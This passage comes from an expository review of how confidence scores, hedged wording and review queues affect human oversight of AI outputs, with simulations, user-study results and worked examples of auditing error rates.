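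The ranking and the measure of its success are also linked, because both depend on the type of error. Wrong numbers have the highest value for ease of repair, and the rule classes all of them as repairable. Distorted scope has the lowest value for ease of repair and the lowest share of errors classed as repairable. Park and colleagues acknowledge this link and note that people may well be able to repair errors that their rule can't. Their experiment shows that a ranking can use knowledge of which errors are repairable, but not that a team would have this knowledge about its own outputs.

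The gain also depends on the hand-set underlying values. Raising them by 0.2 made the review-value ranking slightly worse than the risk ranking after repair (0.888 compared with 0.881). With random changes of up to 0.1, the review-value ranking did better every time, and with changes of up to 0.3, it did better 84% of the time.

Two further tests support multiplying risk by ease of repair. The first kept the same estimate of risk and changed only the formula, which lowered the share left after repair from 0.767 to 0.600, the lowest possible. In the second, a language model estimated the risk for 200 answers, and the same change lowered the share from 0.750 to 0.640. Both tests used the same kinds of planted errors.

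A system in which half the answers are wrong is unusual, so the researchers also varied the error rate. At a 10% error rate, a 20% review budget is large enough to reach every error. The risk ranking left 18.4% of the errors unreviewed, and the review-value ranking left 16.8%. After repair, 65.1% and 54.1% of the errors remained. At a 25% error rate, the review-value ranking was clearly better even at reaching errors, leaving 22.9% unreviewed compared with 32.7%. Perhaps the estimated type of error also helps predict whether an answer is wrong.

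### Live queues and fallible reviewers

A simulation has all the outputs and their marks from the start. In a working system, outputs arrive through the day, and someone has to decide whether to review each one before seeing the rest. A team with time for 200 reviews might set its threshold from the previous day's scores and then find 250 outputs below it. If the 50 it can't check go out anyway, the error rate will be higher than in the simulation. The marks may also be wrong, and the mix of tasks may change after the test.

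The most important omission from these simulations is the human reviewer. Dey and colleagues assume perfect review, and Park and colleagues replace the reviewer with a rule. Suppose reviewers fix 70% of the errors they see and introduce errors into 2% of the correct answers they see. In the queue of 1,000 outputs, random order would then leave about 90 errors instead of 80, and the confidence ranking about 61 instead of 40. The ranking would therefore prevent about 29 more errors than random order, rather than 40 more.

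Even this calculation assumes that reviewers do equally well in both queues. The lowest-confidence outputs may be hard for people as well as for the model. If reviewers fixed only 30% of the errors in the ranked queue but 70% of those in a random sample, the ranking would leave about 85 errors and the random order about 90. The ranking would lose nearly all its benefit, although it would still halve the errors in the simulation.

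## Studies of human reviewers and of systems in use

In the simulated queues, an error counts as found once it reaches a reviewer. In experiments with real people, confidence information often changes which outputs they trust, but it seldom makes their final decisions more accurate. In two experiments with medical questions, people who saw no confidence information accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers. Most participants in these studies were members of the public recruited online, so the results are weaker evidence about trained reviewers.

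### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each case came from 1994 US census data and listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more. They made their own prediction, then chose between it and the prediction of a classifier (not a language model). They gained 5 cents for a right final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

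Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the classifier was right about similar people. These confidence scores were well calibrated, and the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%.

Seeing the classifier's confidence scores led people to rely on it more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to make them rely on it less when its confidence was below 60%. People who did not see the scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide, without seeing the classifier's prediction, whether to hand over a case.

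However, their final accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the classifier 75%, and the classifier was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own answers were still less accurate, so trusting it less did not help. For example, if the classifier is right on 55 of 100 low-confidence cases and a person on 50, a person who keeps their own answers gets five fewer right than one who accepts the classifier's.

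The experiment could have missed a small gain. Each group of 36 people made 1,440 decisions, and even if all were independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 3 percentage points. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also suggest that confidence scores would help more if people knew things the model did not. They tried to give half of the participants this advantage by removing marital status from the classifier's data, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%, so the advantage was small.

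People can also become more accurate with a model's help without learning when to trust it. The same paper discusses an earlier study by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. Information about the model made people accept its answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong, and this raised their accuracy because the model was right so much more often than they were.

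### Showing more confidence than the model has

If people give too little weight to good advice, a calibrated score may not be the best one to show them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment and a person's income level. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074).

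People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a small network to predict these changes and used it to find the display that should produce the most accurate final answers. The displayed confidence had the form

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × |A| + β))

where |A| is the size of the advice's log-odds and α and β are zero or more. If α and β are both 1, for example, advice with a confidence of 0.50 appears as 0.73 and advice with 0.80 appears as 0.92. The recommended answer stays the same.

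They then recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and showed each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Accuracy improved more with the exaggerated version on nearly all tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy with the exaggerated version was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from the two countries.

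This result depends on the advice being more accurate than the people who receive it. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, while people alone had scored 64% and 71%. In simulations, exaggeration added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. A review queue of low-confidence outputs is a much less favourable setting. If a reviewer switches to the model's answer on ten yes-or-no questions and the model is right on only four, the reviewer ends up with two fewer right answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggeration can mislead people and do not recommend their method for practical use.

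Too little confidence also makes AI advice less helpful. In both experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), underconfident AI led people to disregard useful advice, so their accuracy improved less.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated scores in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. In one experiment, people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, they saw the predicted chance that a loan would be repaid and decided whether to approve it. Isotonic regression had lowered the ECE of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008 and that of the loan forecasts from 0.064 to 0.006.

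This large improvement was not enough to make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely. The researchers then adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people respond to risk. It describes the weight that people give to a stated probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 0.71, as in the study, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 79%. A system would therefore display 90% to make people act as if the chance were 79%. People's decisions correlated significantly more with the forecasts when the system made this adjustment than in any of the other versions, but their ratings of trust in the system did not differ.

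Like the exaggeration in the previous experiment, the adjustment raises high probabilities. But a stronger correlation only means that people followed the forecasts more closely, not that they cancelled the right activities. Each version of the rain forecast also had only 30 participants.

### What people infer from an answer's wording

Users of a chatbot usually see no confidence score, so they have to judge an answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well they do this in experiments with 301 participants. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares the AUROC of these estimates with that of the model's own token-based confidence, when the explanations had their default wording:

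| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The size of this overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

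In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates when the opening phrase expressed more confidence and when the explanation was longer, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the opening phrase and the answer.

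Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated, and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, than their estimates with the default explanations. This result is a simulation from existing responses, so people might react differently to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

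Even with matched wording, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. The model did worse than usual on those questions, so people had some sense of when to doubt it. That can still be useful in a review queue if the reviewer can pass doubtful answers to a specialist.

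People also treat an answer that expresses no level of confidence as a confident one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) asked 25 people, in a trivia game about capital cities, whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of both the answers that began with a confident phrase and plain statements such as "The answer is (A)". When the answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A system that flags only some of its doubtful answers may therefore make its other doubtful answers look safe.

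In a longer version of the game, participants got feedback over 50 rounds. For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds, after which its wording always matched its accuracy. This group scored lower than a group whose AI sounded confident only when it was right, and the difference persisted in the later rounds. A few confident errors may therefore make people worse at using a model's confidence, even after the errors stop. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

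### Hedges that carried no information

"I'm not sure" can help people even when it says nothing about which answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet. In two of the groups with AI answers, half of the answers began with a hedge:

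| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Did their own internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with "There is uncertainty, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

The first-person hedge significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

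The researchers added hedges to randomly chosen answers, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions where the AI's answer was hedged and 73.6% of those where it wasn't, both well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedges seem to have made people more careful overall, which helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, more careful reviewers would have few errors to find.

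### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

A more detailed display might help a reviewer find the doubtful part of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and medical questions adapted from the same collection. GPT-4o mini had written the eight answers in advance, and four were right. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

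| Display | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones even without a display, and none of the displays improved accuracy or significantly widened that difference. Shading individual words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%, perhaps because the unshaded words looked trustworthy by comparison.

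The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check less. They clicked a source link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web less often. The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge an answer without outside sources. But accuracy did not rise, so the diagram seems to have replaced those checks without improving on them. Participants were also less confident in their own answers, which is reasonable when questions are hard, but this did not lead them to investigate further.

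These results apply only to typical displays. The scores for answers and steps came from the model's stated confidence, and the shading came from token probabilities. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of their scores. A display whose scores separate right answers from wrong ones well might do better.

### Whether to show reviewers the model's answer first

The group without AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment shows what people could do when they had no model's answer to influence them. Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, the share of its wrong answers that people accepted is

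agreement − accuracy + 0.5

For the group that saw answers without hedges, this gives 0.809 − 0.639 + 0.5 = 0.67, so they caught about a third of the AI's errors. People who saw answers hedged with "I'm not sure" caught about 48%, and people who never saw the AI's answers got 66% of the same questions right. These rates are approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model rather than simple counts.

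The AI's answers helped on the questions it got right. By the same method, people were right on about 95% of those when they saw its answers and 83% when they did not. If q is the AI's accuracy, seeing its answers improves the overall result when

0.95q + 0.33(1 − q) > 0.83q + 0.66(1 − q)

or when q is above about 0.73. This assumes that people would catch the same share of errors whatever the AI's accuracy, which is doubtful, since they may check a more accurate AI less. It still suggests that the best procedure depends on which outputs reach the reviewer. Outputs sent for review because of low confidence may well be right less than 73% of the time, and a reviewer might do better on these by answering before looking at the model's answer.

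Answering independently did not take longer in this experiment: people without AI spent 1.57 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 minutes for those who saw AI answers without hedges. It would take longer for a 20-page summary, because the reviewer would have to write a second summary. A reviewer could instead choose a few key facts from the source before opening the model's version.

### Expert players and clinicians

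Experts should be better at spotting a model's errors because they know more about the subject. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents in 24 matches, and the teams did better than either people or AI alone. Across 1,440 decisions about AI suggestions, the players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and relied on a misleading one in 1.7%.

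When a player and the AI disagreed, which was when players most needed help, the AI's reported confidence was close to chance at showing whether the AI was right. A score can have a good AUROC over all questions and still fail on disagreements, because many of the easy questions it does well on are ones that the expert and the model both get right. Anyone choosing a score for expert reviewers should therefore test it on outputs that the experts would dispute.

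Players were also reluctant to give up a wrong first answer. When one AI suggestion agreed with that answer, they failed to use another suggestion that was right in 64.5% of cases, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Answering first thus protects people from copying the model's errors, but it can also make them less willing to correct a wrong answer.

In medicine, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied decision support for breast cancer. Low AI confidence significantly reduced trust in the system and agreement with it, and lengthened the time to a diagnosis. Confidence scores are meant to produce this response, but slower, more sceptical decisions are better only if they are correct more often.

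A clinician's own confidence is a poor substitute for that measurement. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), nine senior and seven junior clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics worked with and without an AI tool. Their confidence in their diagnoses rose significantly when they used it, but their accuracy did not. Trust scores were similar in the "AI First" and "Human First" groups, but the order may still have affected their diagnoses. With so few clinicians, only a large difference would have been detectable.

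*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a related effect in an experiment with about 200 people, who felt more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice was right or wrong made a smaller difference to their confidence, about 0.14 points. If a model's high certainty makes reviewers more confident, their reported confidence is not an independent check on its answer.

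### Working systems that route outputs by confidence

None of these studies follows a working system that sends its least confident outputs to people. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) comes closest in subject because it studies content moderation, with a model making many of the decisions alone so that people don't have to judge every post. But it is also a controlled experiment, not a record of moderation on a platform. These studies therefore don't show how much confidence routing lowers error rates in daily work.

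To judge such a system, we would need to know which confidence score and threshold the operator uses, what share of outputs people review, and how many errors there are before and after review. We would also need to know whether anyone checks a random sample of the accepted outputs. If we know only that people review 20% of documents, we can judge the workload but not the quality of the results.

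Even good figures from before and after the change would not isolate the effect of the confidence scores. Suppose an operator's error rate falls from 8% to 4% after it starts sending the least confident 20% of outputs to reviewers. In the same month, it also switched to a better model. The least confident outputs contain half of all errors, but they are difficult, so reviewers fix only 40% of the errors among them. In a random selection of outputs, reviewers would fix 70%. If reviewers introduce no errors of their own, the error rates are:

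| Arrangement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Old model, no review | 8.0% |
| New model, no review | 5.0% |
| New model, random 20% reviewed | 4.3% |
| New model, least confident 20% reviewed | 4.0% |

The new model accounts for 3 of the 4 points, and having any review accounts for another 0.7. Choosing outputs for review by confidence adds only 0.3, and recalibration that keeps the outputs in the same order adds nothing. An operator that published only the first and last figures could easily attribute the halving of errors to its confidence scores.

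Staff, instructions and the mix of tasks also tend to change when an organisation introduces a new system. Random assignment can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the system. The operator could send half of each day's outputs to a queue ordered by confidence and the other half to a randomly chosen queue of the same size, with the same reviewers for both. It could also show the confidence score for only a random half of the items in each queue, to measure the effect of displaying it.

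Small gains would still be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4.3% and 4.0%, the operator would have to mark nearly 70,000 randomly sampled outputs from each half. Detecting a difference between 4.3% and 3.0% would take about 3,300 from each half.

### Auditing accepted outputs

The review queue can't show how many errors the system accepts, because nobody reviews the accepted outputs. User complaints are a poor measure of these errors because many users won't notice them. An operator therefore needs the random checks of accepted outputs described in the section on error rates.

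The operator can learn more about its threshold by sampling more heavily just above it, provided that it weights the results correctly. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the system accepts 8,000 outputs a month, of which 7,000 have scores above 0.98 and 1,000 have lower scores. Auditors check 200 from each group and find 2 errors among the high scores and 12 among the low ones. The estimated error rate for all accepted outputs is

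(7,000 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.06) / 8,000 = 1.6%

Dividing the 14 errors by the 400 audited outputs would give an error rate of 3.5%, which is far too high because half of those outputs came from the riskier eighth. Based on the audit, raising the threshold to 0.98 would send reviewers 1,000 more outputs, about 60 of them wrong.

Auditors can miss errors for the same reasons reviewers do. If they accept half of the model's wrong answers, as people did in the medical experiments, a true error rate of 4% will look like 2%. For tasks with short answers, auditors can answer some items without seeing the model's output, and a second person can compare their answers with the model's. For longer outputs, the operator can add known errors to the audit and count how many the auditors find. If they find 70 of 100, the operator can estimate the true error rate by dividing the measured rate by about 0.7.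 Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though, so the true rate could be higher than this estimate.

The same method can measure the catch rate in the review queue, which the cost-based threshold depends on. If the catch rate is low, an operator may gain more by giving reviewers extra time or better sources than by improving the confidence score.
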